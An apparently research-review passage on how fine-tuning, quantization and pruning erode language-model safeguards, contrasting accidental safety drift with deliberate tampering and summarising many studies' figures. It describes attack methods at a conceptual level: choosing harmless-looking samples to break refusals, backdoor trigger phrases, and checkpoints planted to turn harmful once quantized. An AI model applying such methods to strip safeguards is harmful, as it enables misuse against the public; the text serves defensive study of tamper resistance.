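# Accidental safety drift and intentional tampering as threat models for weight modification

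## Two threat models for changes to model weights

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set in two broad stages. Pre-training teaches the model to predict text and gives it most of its knowledge. Post-training then adjusts the same numbers so that the model follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Here, a *safeguard* means a property trained into the weights that limits harmful use, such as refusing to help with a weapon or lacking the hazardous knowledge to do so.

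Anyone who can change a model's weights can also change its safeguards. The problem is most serious for *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download and change, though some companies also let customers retrain closed models through a paid service. A clinic might retrain a model on its own letters and not notice that the model now refuses less often. This is *accidental drift*, the loss of a safeguard as a side effect of a change made for another purpose. *Intentional tampering* is a change made in order to remove or weaken a safeguard. Developers would like one defense to cover both, but whether it can depends first on the *threat model*, a statement of who changes the model, what they want, what they can do and what counts as failure.

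### How safeguards sit in the weights

Refusal seems to occupy a rather small part of a network. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) studied two pairs of open-weight models. The models in each pair shared an architecture, but only one had had safety training. The researchers copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into its partner and counted the harmful requests that the hybrid refused. Models of this type alternate attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each position separately. In the first pair, the hybrid with all the MLP weights copied refused 19, 17 and 27 out of 30 prompts on three sets of harmful prompts. With the attention weights copied instead, it refused 5, 2 and 10. When the researchers then added MLP layers in blocks of four, the block spanning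 layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. In five of those searches, though, adding another safety-trained block sometimes lowered refusal. The samples are small and include only prompts on which the two models of a pair disagreed, so the counts are evidence of where refusal is located but little evidence of how strong it is.

Other studies narrow the location further. An earlier pruning study that Zong and colleagues cite traced safety-critical regions to about 3% of parameters. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews work that found 50 attention heads mediating safety in Llama models, and work in which a single neuron was enough to bypass the guardrails. One study points to attention heads and another to MLPs, probably partly because disabling a component and transplanting it are different tests. But the studies agree that safety is concentrated in a small part of the model, which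 helps explain why a targeted edit can be small. Accidental drift is harder to explain this way, because ordinary retraining changes many weights slightly, and how much of that change affects the safeguard depends on the data and the settings.

*Weight modification* is any change to a trained model's parameters, and four kinds recur in the research. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on new data. The training algorithm repeatedly calculates how to change each weight to make the example answers more likely, then takes a small step in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

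*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and memory than full fine-tuning. It keeps the original weight matrices fixed, trains two thin matrices for each one, and adds their product to the original. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

*Quantization* rounds weights so they can be stored with fewer bits. At four bits, a weight can take only 16 values, and the model needs much less memory. *Pruning* sets some weights to zero or removes parts of the network, usually to save memory or time.

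People do all four operations for ordinary reasons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) also lists all four among the interventions that can impair a model's safety. The type of operation therefore does not show whether a change was an accident or an attack.

### Safety and security

Older industries have long separated the two problems. In nuclear power, safety work prevents accidents and security work stops people who mean harm, and each has its own treaties and experts. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) applies this distinction to AI. The paper defines safety as preventing harm that a system may do to the world around it, mostly without assuming an adversary, and security as protecting the system itself, including its guardrails, against people who set out to break it.

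Accidents have fairly stable frequencies, so an engineer can estimate them from data and reduce the expected loss. But attackers adapt. If ordinary use triggers a fault once in a million times, an attacker who controls the trigger can set it off every time. Security work therefore minimizes the largest loss an adversary can cause, and researchers often dismiss a defense after one successful adaptive attack, meaning an attack designed with that defense in mind. Qi, Huang and colleagues warn against dismissing a defense's value for safety on the same grounds. They cite work on image classifiers in which a defense that attackers had already bypassed still made the classifier more robust to common image corruptions. They also point out that safety and security can conflict. For example, adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks, often reduces accuracy on normal inputs.

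*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) applies the framework to changed weights. *Average-case safety* concerns whether an average user of an open-weight model will accidentally remove its safeguards and deploy a less safe model. *Worst-case security* concerns whether any adversary can remove them. The paper focuses on worst-case security because safeguards on a model that could help cause critical harm fail their purpose if even one determined person can remove them. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes a "safety regime" of accidental misuse from a "security regime" of motivated attackers with varying skill and budget.

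### The two aims as formulas

Let θ stand for the released weights and m for a modification, so that m(θ) is the changed model. H measures harmfulness. It could be the StrongREJECT score, a 0 to 1 rating of how fully and usefully a model answers harmful requests. U measures general usefulness, for instance accuracy on a knowledge test. In the accidental case the quantity to keep low is an average:

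E[ H(m(θ)) ], where m is a random draw from the changes that ordinary users make.

In the adversarial case it is a maximum:

max H(m(θ)), over all m that cost at most B and satisfy U(m(θ)) ≥ (1 − δ)U(θ).

B is the attacker's budget, in training steps, computing time, data or money. The condition on U excludes attacks that make the model compliant but useless, since a model that agrees to everything but can no longer write a coherent paragraph doesn't help anyone do harm. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses δ = 0.1. It runs 40 trials for each pair of model and attack and keeps the most harmful result that loses no more than 10% of the model's score on a general knowledge test.

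If every ordinary change falls within the attacker's limits, a low maximum implies a low average, so a defense that is good enough for the second formula should also be good enough for the first. In practice, ordinary changes may exceed those limits. A company may fine-tune for longer than the attacker a defense was built to stop, or accept a loss of general ability that the utility condition rules out. A developer can infer very little about the worst case from a low average.

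A calculation with invented numbers shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose one fine-tuning run removes a safeguard with probability 0.2 and runs are independent. The safeguard survives a single run four times in five. For someone who can retry, the chance that at least one of n runs removes it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.67 for 5 runs and 0.99 for 20.

Now suppose an ordinary user also makes 20 runs and keeps the one that best answers customers' questions. If skill at that task is unrelated to the safeguard, the model the user keeps has lost the safeguard with probability 0.2, the same as after a single run. The attacker and the user did the same amount of training but used different criteria to choose which model to keep.

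The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the outcome depended only on the model, not on the random seed or the settings, an attack that failed on the first run would also fail on the twentieth. Real defenses may not be this consistent. Qi, Wei and colleagues broke two of them partly by repeating the original attacks with new random seeds.

### Comparing the two cases

| | Accidental drift | Intentional tampering |
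|---|---|---|
| Actor | A developer, company or hobbyist adapting a model | Anyone who wants the safeguard gone |
| Goal | Better results on a harmless task, or a cheaper model to run | Harmful or unrestricted answers from a model that still works |
| Budget | Whatever the task justifies, sometimes a great deal | At most B, usually too little to train a model from scratch |
| Search effort | Tries some settings and keeps the run that does best at the task | Tries many settings and keeps the run with the weakest safeguard |
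| Defender's remaining control | Advice, tests and repairs that a willing user will apply | None over downloaded weights |
| Criterion of failure | Average harmfulness after ordinary changes is too high | One affordable change gives a harmful and capable model |

Once weights are public, a developer cannot monitor their use or recall them, and Casper and colleagues add that users can easily switch off filters that run outside the model. A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself keeps far more control over both well-meaning and malicious customers. Even with open weights, though, users who might weaken safety by accident may cooperate with the developer. Someone who wants a polite customer-service model will probably rerun a safety test, or mix some refusal examples into the training data, if the documentation recommends it. An attacker will ignore that advice, so simple measures like these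 work only against accidental drift.

The two groups probably also differ in size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the concern. An average over all users barely reflects these actors, so it is suitable for estimating how often ordinary products will misbehave but not for estimating the risk of a rare catastrophe.

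### Why the weights do not show intent

Hossain and colleagues define accidental and malicious tampering by what the actor intends. The two formulas use a closely related distinction, whether someone selected the change to defeat the safeguard. The changed weights contain no record of that. Two people who fine-tune the same model on the same harmless dataset, with the same settings and seed, will produce identical files even if one wants a better homework tutor and the other chose the dataset after reading that it erodes refusals.

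Forensic tools can narrow down what happened to a model. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from weights alone, and others that test whether two models were trained independently. These methods can help identify a model and how it was changed, but evidence of why someone changed it has to come from elsewhere, such as messages, logs or discarded training runs. A defense built into the weights can't infer intent either. It responds only to the updates, so it can't resist deliberate tampering while allowing well-meant changes unless their updates differ.

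People who deliberately try to get around safeguards are not always malicious. Qi, Huang and colleagues mention casual users who feed a system adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for fun. A researcher might remove a model's refusals because it keeps declining legitimate questions about toxicology. This is intentional tampering by the definition above, since the researcher chose the change for its effect on the safeguard, but it isn't malicious. For a test of a defense, it is more useful to specify the selection rule than the intent. The rule covers which changes the tester tried and what score they used to choose among them.

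### Conditions for a successful defense

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) sets out four conditions that a defense against deliberate fine-tuning would have to meet. The attacker trains the released model on harmful examples, but has a limited number of training steps and too little money to train a model from scratch. The defender chooses a threshold φ, the highest acceptable harmfulness score. Here θ′ denotes the defended weights, and θ′[t] denotes those weights after t steps of harmful training.

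The first condition, resistance, has a strong and a weak form. Strong resistance requires H(θ′[t]) ≤ φ for every t, so no amount of such training makes the model harmful. Under weak resistance, the model will eventually cross the threshold φ, but the goal is to maximize the number of steps this takes, ideally beyond the attacker's budget.

Stability requires U(θ′) ≈ U(θ), meaning that before any attack, the defended model should be about as good at harmless tasks as the original. The utility condition in the attacker's formula is a separate check that applies after the attack. The paper adds that the defense should not make a model easier to trick by prompting.

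Generalization requires the defense to hold against harmful data that the defender never had. In the easier version, the attacker's data comes from the same domain as the defender's, as when each has a separate sample of toxic text. In the harder version, the attacker uses data from a different domain, such as harmful questions and answers when the defender trained against toxic text.

Trainability requires the defended model to learn a harmless new task about as well as the original, in a similar number of steps: |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε, where t₁ and t₂ are the steps each model needs and ε is a small tolerance. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* treats this condition as optional, since a model that nobody can train is still safe from harmful training. The condition can hardly be optional when both threat models matter, because accidental drift happens during ordinary adaptation, and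 a defense that blocks adaptation prevents drift only by ruling out that use of the model. According to the paper, people with harmless aims would then come under pressure to undo the defense, and their methods would become available to everyone else.

Most of the difficulty lies in weak resistance, because the number of training steps is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. To judge whether resistance to 1,000 steps would deter a real attacker, one must convert those steps into time, money and data. The choice of φ also matters. A defender can require that the attacked model be no more harmful than the original was before any attack, or only that it be less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. The immunization paper treats the looser standard as a starting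 goal for research, not as a real defense. Its conditions cover supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) but not reinforcement learning or direct editing of weights.

### Safe ratings as a model of a bounded claim

No developer can test every possible change to a model, so any claim of *tamper resistance*, the effort needed to remove a safeguard while keeping the model useful, has to state its limits. Qi, Wei and colleagues give the example of burglary safes, where a TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. According to the *Department of Defense Physical Security Equipment Guide* by Elkins and Farrar (2000), TL means resistant to hand and power tools, TR adds cutting torches, TX adds explosives, and the number is the minutes of work. The rating also depends on which surfaces are tested. Under the scope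 of ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), testers attack only the door and front face for plain TL-15, while TL-15X6 covers all six sides.

A safe's rating specifies the attacker's skill, tools, time and point of attack, and people don't take it as a guarantee that the safe will stay shut. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) explains that any safe can be opened, and that safes differ in how long entry takes, the resources it requires and the evidence it leaves. According to Blaze, the ratings are not strict bounds, because a better tool can shorten the time and real burglary usually takes longer than the laboratory test. For example, a government container with a forced-entry rating of zero minutes may take an hour or more to open in the field, and opening it attracts attention.

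Comparing model weights to a safe can make the weights look more secure than they are. A burglar has limited time to open one safe in someone else's building. Someone who has downloaded a model can work at home, restore the original file after every failure, and share a copy with the safeguards removed with thousands of others. The attacker therefore works in roughly laboratory conditions. A test budget for weights should count total effort across all retries, and it has no added margin from the practical difficulties that help protect a safe.

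Qi, Wei and colleagues accept that a defense is real progress even if it only makes harmless fine-tuning less likely to break safeguards, as long as its developers state that threat model. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), a recent method, states its threat model explicitly. The provider releases most weights for training but protects a small safety-critical part, and the attacker can change only the exposed weights. The paper excludes attempts to delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected part because, by its estimate, these take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. This exclusion matters little for accidental drift, since a user with a harmless task seldom has reason to remove a working component, but the claim of protection against an attacker depends entirely on that estimate.

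## Experiments on safety lost by accident through fine-tuning and compression

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided the first evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight chat model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed chat model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through a paid service. They trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a collection of questions and answers about images. Each run went through the data once, and the Llama runs used the officially recommended settings.

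Before and after training, the researchers gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
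| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Deliberate attacks in the same study did much more damage than training on a whole harmless dataset. Training on ten openly harmful examples raised the rate of the worst kind of answer to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50.0% for Llama. Still, a company that customized a model with harmless data and safety-tested only the original would not have known that its version gave such answers several times as often.

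How much safety a model lost depended partly on settings that ordinary users choose for other reasons. When fine-tuning Llama on the Alpaca data, a higher learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples averaged into each training step) generally raised the harmfulness rate. Qi and colleagues suggest that larger and less stable updates push the model further from its safety training. More passes through the data did not reliably raise the rate, perhaps because an overtrained model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others. Mixing 250 refusal examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but with 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

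### Why harmless data weakens refusals

The 2023 paper suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that practice at being helpful might be making it less cautious. Later evidence favors something close to the second explanation. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of Llama3-8B-Instruct, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. They found one direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, and another that separates complying answers from refusals. In the middle layers the two directions are nearly perpendicular, so activations can change along one without changing much along the other.

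After harmless fine-tuning, the activations for harmful and harmless requests still formed clearly separate groups. The reading along the compliance direction rose, including on harmful requests. The model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but it complied more often. These measurements come from a single model, and the researchers did not alter the activations to test whether the shift causes the harmful answers.

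They also tested the idea by using it to filter training data. They scored each sample by how strongly it should push the model towards compliance, removed the top 20% from 10,000 random samples, and fine-tuned on the rest. The unmodified Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 11% of the requests in DirectHarm4, a set of plainly worded harmful requests. This rose to 61.75% after training on unfiltered Alpaca data, and to 32.5% after training on filtered data. On HarmBench, a broader test, the corresponding figures were 9.5%, 47.5% and 14.5%. Training on Dolly did more damage, with 80.5% on DirectHarm4 unfiltered and 47% filtered. Filtering therefore prevented a good part of the loss, but the model trained on filtered Dolly data still gave harmful answers on DirectHarm4 more than four times as often as the original.

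How much safety a model loses depends heavily on which samples a user happens to train on. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on just 1,000 Alpaca samples at a time. With random samples, harmful answers on DirectHarm4 rose to 26.25%. With the 1,000 highest-scoring samples they rose to 47%, and with the 1,000 lowest-scoring they fell to 0.75%, well below the original model. The more damaging samples tended to be open-ended questions with longer answers. The loss also depends on the starting model. Unfiltered Alpaca data raised the rate for the older Llama3-8B-Instruct only from 12.75% to 23.75%.

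In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied when training a model to answer harmless requests it would have refused also makes it answer harmful ones. Models refuse some harmless requests, for instance because the wording sounds dangerous. Training on a helpful answer to such a request replaces a refusal with compliance, as harmful fine-tuning does. If the model would have answered the request anyway, the example teaches it little about refusing.

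In these experiments, training on harmless requests weakened the model's refusal of harmful ones only when two conditions held together. The model had to refuse the harmless requests often at first, and the requests had to lack a surface shortcut, a superficial feature that the model could learn to disregard while otherwise refusing as before. In the clearest comparison, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially refused 91% of the harmless requests in one training set and 94% in another, but only the second set offered a shortcut. The model answered 69% of harmful test requests without a refusal phrase after training on the first set, compared with 5% after training on the second.

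Each condition used a single random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown. A gap of 0.64 is hard to attribute to chance, but the smaller differences between the other conditions are weak evidence of real effects. When the shortcut was absent but the initial refusal rate was only 0.33, attack success was 0.11, so removing the shortcut was not enough either.

A second experiment varied only how often the model initially refused the training requests. Wang and colleagues made four versions of the same 100 harmless examples, with identical answers. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in these versions. After training, its average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively, compared with 1.00 after training on the unaltered examples. This experiment also used one seed.

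It is less clear how much everyday drift this mechanism explains, because models seldom refuse requests like those in Alpaca. An honest user would most likely trigger it when trying to fix excessive refusals. A hospital's toxicology unit, for example, might train a model to answer legitimate questions about poisons that the model keeps refusing. Those examples could weaken refusals far more than the same number of customer-service letters, and a check for harmful content would not flag them.

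The two 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data makes models less safe. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. The models then had harmfulness scores between 1.00 and 1.13 on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful instructions, where 1 means a clear refusal. Zhang and colleagues, however, saw harmful answers on DirectHarm4 rise more than fivefold. Differences in the amount of training probably explain part of the gap. When Zhang and colleagues used only 1,000 random Alpaca samples, harmful answers rose modestly on HarmBench, from 9.5% to 14%, and fell on a third test, from 7.93% to 5.17%. The studies also used different judges, test requests and models. An accident rate for harmless fine-tuning would therefore mean very little unless it was reported with the data, length of training and model used.

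### Harmless-looking data chosen to do damage

In 2023 Qi and colleagues warned that attackers might look for the harmless data that weakens safety most. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed that this works in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*. After removing openly harmful entries from Alpaca or Dolly, they selected 100 of the remaining samples and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on them. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the original model scored 1.18.

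| Training data | Harmfulness with Alpaca | Harmfulness with Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random samples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| The full dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 samples selected to weaken safety | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The selected samples were about as damaging as 100 openly harmful examples, which gave 3.55. Guan and colleagues tested seven models and found that samples chosen with one model also weakened other models, so an attacker does not need to repeat the search for every target.

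The attack lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversational ability, from 5.40 to 3.85 with the selected Alpaca samples and to 3.48 with the Dolly ones. These losses of 29% and 36% are far above the 10% that TamperBench allows, although TamperBench uses a different test of usefulness. Random samples lowered the score further, to 3.61 and 2.91, and training on the full datasets lowered it to 3.92 and 3.36. The loss therefore seems to come from the fine-tuning itself rather than from choosing damaging samples.

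Choosing data because it weakens a safeguard is intentional tampering by the definitions used here. Yet every example in the file is harmless, and a company offering fine-tuning as a service would find nothing to object to. Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content, flagged none of the examples in the main dataset of Wang and colleagues. An attack of this kind therefore differs from an accident only in how someone picked the samples. In the table, selection raised the Alpaca result from 1.13 to 3.47 with the same source dataset and the same number of samples.

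A ranking like DataShield's can help a provider remove risky samples or an attacker select them. To check their method, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on the 1,000 highest-ranked Dolly samples. The rate of harmful answers on DirectHarm4 reached 84.75%, compared with 21.5% after training on random samples.

### How rounding can erase a safety update

Compression can weaken safeguards without training the model on new examples. The simplest form of quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value on a fixed grid, which can erase changes made by safety training. Suppose the grid has a step of 0.25, with values such as 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and safety training moves a weight from 0.27 to 0.37. Both round to 0.25, because the halfway point to 0.5 is 0.375, so the compressed weight is the same as it would have been without safety training. If training had moved the weight to 0.38,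 it would have rounded to 0.5, increasing the change from 0.11 to 0.25.

Rounding errors can largely cancel across a model's billions of weights. If grid values are 0.25 apart and the weights are spread evenly between them, an update of 0.10 carries 40% of the weights past a halfway point. Those weights each move by 0.25 and the rest don't move, so the average change is still 0.10. The safety update is therefore preserved on average, with noise added to each weight. But if the weights start exactly on grid values, any update smaller than half a step is lost, because each weight rounds back to its starting value.

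Even much finer rounding can erase updates. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that converting weights to bf16, a common 16-bit format, discards most reinforcement learning updates at the usual learning rates, though it studied training efficiency and accuracy, not safety. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites an experiment on safeguards that remove knowledge, in which quantized models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information they had been trained to forget.

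### Refusals after quantization and pruning

Measurements differ on how much this noise affects refusals. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest losses. Kadadekar tested six models in full precision and in up to eight compressed formats, for a total of 51 versions. Some of the compressed versions were GGUF files, a format for running models on personal computers, at eight bits down to two. The rest used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that choose the 4-bit values using sample text.

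In nine versions, refusals fell by at least 10 percentage points while answer quality fell by no more than 2 points or rose. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. The worst was a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68.18 points while its text-similarity score rose by 8.49 points, so a check of quality alone would have missed the problem. GGUF did better, as no version with four or more bits changed the refusal rate by more than 2.73 points, according to the study's AI judge. Losses were larger at three and two bits.

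Other studies found much smaller effects. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared eight models with fewer than two billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits, using labels from two human annotators to correct for automatic scoring errors. On average, 4-bit quantization raised harmful compliance by 2.6 points. A keyword detector, which counts an answer as a refusal if it contains certain phrases, measured a 4.7-point drop in refusals, even after the researchers had repaired it. Before the repair, it found only a third of the refusals in a sample that deliberately included some of its known failures.

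An average change of a few points can hide large differences between models. By the repaired detector's count, four of the eight models answered a significantly larger share of harmful prompts at four bits, with increases of up to 18.5 points, and none answered a significantly smaller share. At eight bits, Abbas and colleagues found a significant change only in SmolLM2-1.7B, the model that had worsened the most at four bits. The share of harmful prompts it answered fell by 10.2 points.

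In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) found no loss of safety at four bits in any of six models. They measured the share of answers to 313 harmful prompts that scored at least 0.5 on StrongREJECT. For Gemma 2 9B the share was 2.2% at both 16 and 4 bits, and for Qwen3-8B it fell from 6.7% to 5.4%. At eight bits, the share rose slightly for some models and fell slightly for others.

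One of the six was a version of Qwen3-4B with its refusals already removed by weight editing. Its share of harmful answers fell from 90.4% to 87.5% when its weights were rounded to four bits. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding partly erased the edit, just as it can erase safety training. This is mathematically possible, but the difference is about nine prompts, and the model still refused none of them outright.

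*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) provides the best explanation for the disagreement. It tested three models with three to four billion parameters. Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious at four bits. It complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past refusals, down from 45%. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen2.5-3B became less cautious. When the test supplied the first words of a compliant answer, the 4-bit model continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change at four bits, and none of the three models changed significantly at eight bits.

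Kaya then tested whether any change of the same size would have had the same effect. For the two models that had shifted, he built versions whose weights differed from the original by as much as the 4-bit copy's did, but in a random pattern. Refusals in these versions moved up or down by several points, and the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding error gave estimated shifts in the opposite direction, and doubling the error made each shift larger. So the direction of the change depends on the particular rounding error, not on the number of bits.

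This would explain why two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently. Q4_K_M, a popular GGUF format, changed neither of Kaya's two sensitive models. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B. In Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B, however, the refusal rate fell by 22.73 points. The two studies used different prompts, and probably different tools to make the files. Either way, a label such as "4-bit AWQ" is not enough to predict whether a model will still refuse.

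There is much less evidence on pruning. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, gave six models 100 harmful prompts each and compared the answers before and after compression. To prune the models, they set the smallest 10% or 20% of the weights in most layers to zero. They report how many prompts changed outcome and how many of those changes were lost refusals. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the refusals gained. The table shows totals across the six models.

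| Change | Refusals lost (of 600 prompts) | Refusals gained (of 600 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | 19 | 24 |
| 4-bit quantization | 34 | 46 |
| Pruning 10% of weights | 28 | 35 |
| Pruning 20% of weights | 44 | 40 |

In Li and colleagues' counts, removing 20% of the weights is the only change that caused a net loss of refusals, and the loss was small. The counts support their conclusion that compression systematically degrades guardrails only if one ignores the refusals gained. Kaya's results are also a reason not to read much into single changed answers. An 8-bit copy left the overall rate the same but changed the outcome for 3% to 10% of prompts, because many answers were close to the boundary between refusing and complying.

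Individual models do give reason for concern. With 20% of its weights removed, Llama-3.2-1B lost 14 refusals and gained 10, and Qwen-2.5-7B lost seven and gained two. However, the detector counted any answer containing a word such as "dangerous" or "illegal" as a refusal, so it would have classed a harmful answer with a warning attached as safe.

Together, the studies suggest that 8-bit quantization seldom changes refusals much. At four bits the average effect is small, but some quantized models lose most of their refusals without a noticeable drop in general quality. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the quantization step to restore refusals lost in fine-tuning.

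### Social bias under compression

Many audits of compressed models include social bias in their overall safety score, but bias can change independently of refusals. The usual test is BBQ, which asks questions about people from different social groups. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the right response is to say so.

In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) ran 12,148 such questions through three models, five times at each level of precision. They took the questions on which the uncompressed model never chose the stereotyped answer and counted how many drew that answer at least once after quantization.

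| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

This count can only detect deterioration, because it starts from questions that drew no stereotyped answers before compression. Some stereotyped answers would have appeared by chance if the researchers had run the uncompressed model again, but chance probably accounts for little of the deterioration, because the figures at eight bits were very low. Rath and Maliakkal also found that questions that had always drawn the stereotyped answer did so less consistently at three bits. Across all questions, however, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% at full precision to 24.2% at three bits.

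The decline is steeper between four and three bits than between any higher bit widths. At four bits, Abbas and colleagues found a significant change on BBQ, a bias benchmark, in only two of their eight small models; one improved and one got worse. Neither was SmolLM2-1.7B, whose refusals fell the most, so tests of bias and refusal are poor substitutes for each other.

### Why compression is easier to test than fine-tuning

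A developer can make the standard compressed versions of a model before release and test every one. The formats in Kadadekar's study amount to eight files per model. Quantization normally produces the same file each time once the method, its settings and any sample text are fixed, so the developer can test the exact weights that people will run, publish them, and hold back any version that fails. Finding the most harmful of eight files takes no more work than calculating their average, so worst-case security is as easy to measure for these files as average-case safety.

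Fine-tuning has no such fixed set of options, because users choose their own examples, learning rate, batch size and length of training, and can always train further. There are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to pick 100 samples from a set of 10,000, even with every other setting fixed, and Guan and colleagues showed that this choice can determine whether a model still refuses harmful requests. A developer can try a few popular datasets, as TamperBench does in its harmless runs. This gives a rough estimate of the damage to safety for users with similar data and settings, but no upper limit on the damage other data could do.

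Tests of a standard list of compression settings also miss some cases. Other people often make the 4-bit copies, using tools and settings that the developer never tried. A customer who fine-tunes a model and then compresses it has to test it again, because nobody has tested the resulting weights. An attacker can round the weights in a way that nobody listed. Testing the standard settings can make accidents from compression rare, but it offers little protection against people who want to remove the safeguard.

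### Checkpoints that turn harmful when compressed

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, which anyone can upload for others to use. Kaya and Kadadekar both cite work by Egashira and colleagues in which an attacker prepares a checkpoint that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once someone quantizes it. This is possible because quantization rounds many different weights to the same value, so two full-precision models can have the same compressed version even if one refuses harmful requests and the other doesn't. Testing the uploaded checkpoint may therefore give no information about the safety of the quantized copy that people will run.

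Qi and colleagues had already hidden harmful behavior in a fine-tuned model in 2023. Their version of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests, but to 63.3% when the requests contained a secret phrase. That attack requires someone who knows the phrase to type it, whereas an honest user triggers the harmful behavior in a prepared checkpoint by running a routine command to reduce memory use.

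This is intentional tampering, because the checkpoint's creator chose the weights so that compressing them would remove a safeguard. To the user it looks like accidental drift, since they changed the weights for another purpose. Accident rates measured on ordinary models don't predict how often this will happen, because the attack can work on everyone who compresses the file in the expected way. Unlike in other kinds of tampering, though, the person making the final change wants the safeguard to work. They can protect themselves by testing the compressed copy instead of the file they downloaded, provided the test covers the behavior that the creator planted.

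## Methods that protect safety-relevant parameters or supervise fine-tuning

If refusals depend mostly on a small part of a network, preventing fine-tuning from changing that part might preserve them. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, where they also estimated that about 3% of parameters are critical for safety.

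### Finding the weights that refusal depends on

The researchers worked with two open-weight chat models, Llama2-7B-chat and Llama2-13B-chat. They used one set of harmful requests with refusals and one set of harmless instructions with helpful answers. For each set they gave every weight an importance score:

I(Wᵢⱼ) = average of | Wᵢⱼ × ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ |

L measures how improbable the answer in an example is under the model, and a weight's score estimates how much L would change if that weight were set to zero. A weight can score highly on both the safety and usefulness examples, because a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it. Wei and colleagues therefore selected the weights that ranked near the top for safety but not for usefulness. They call these weights safety-critical neurons, although each is a single entry in a weight matrix.

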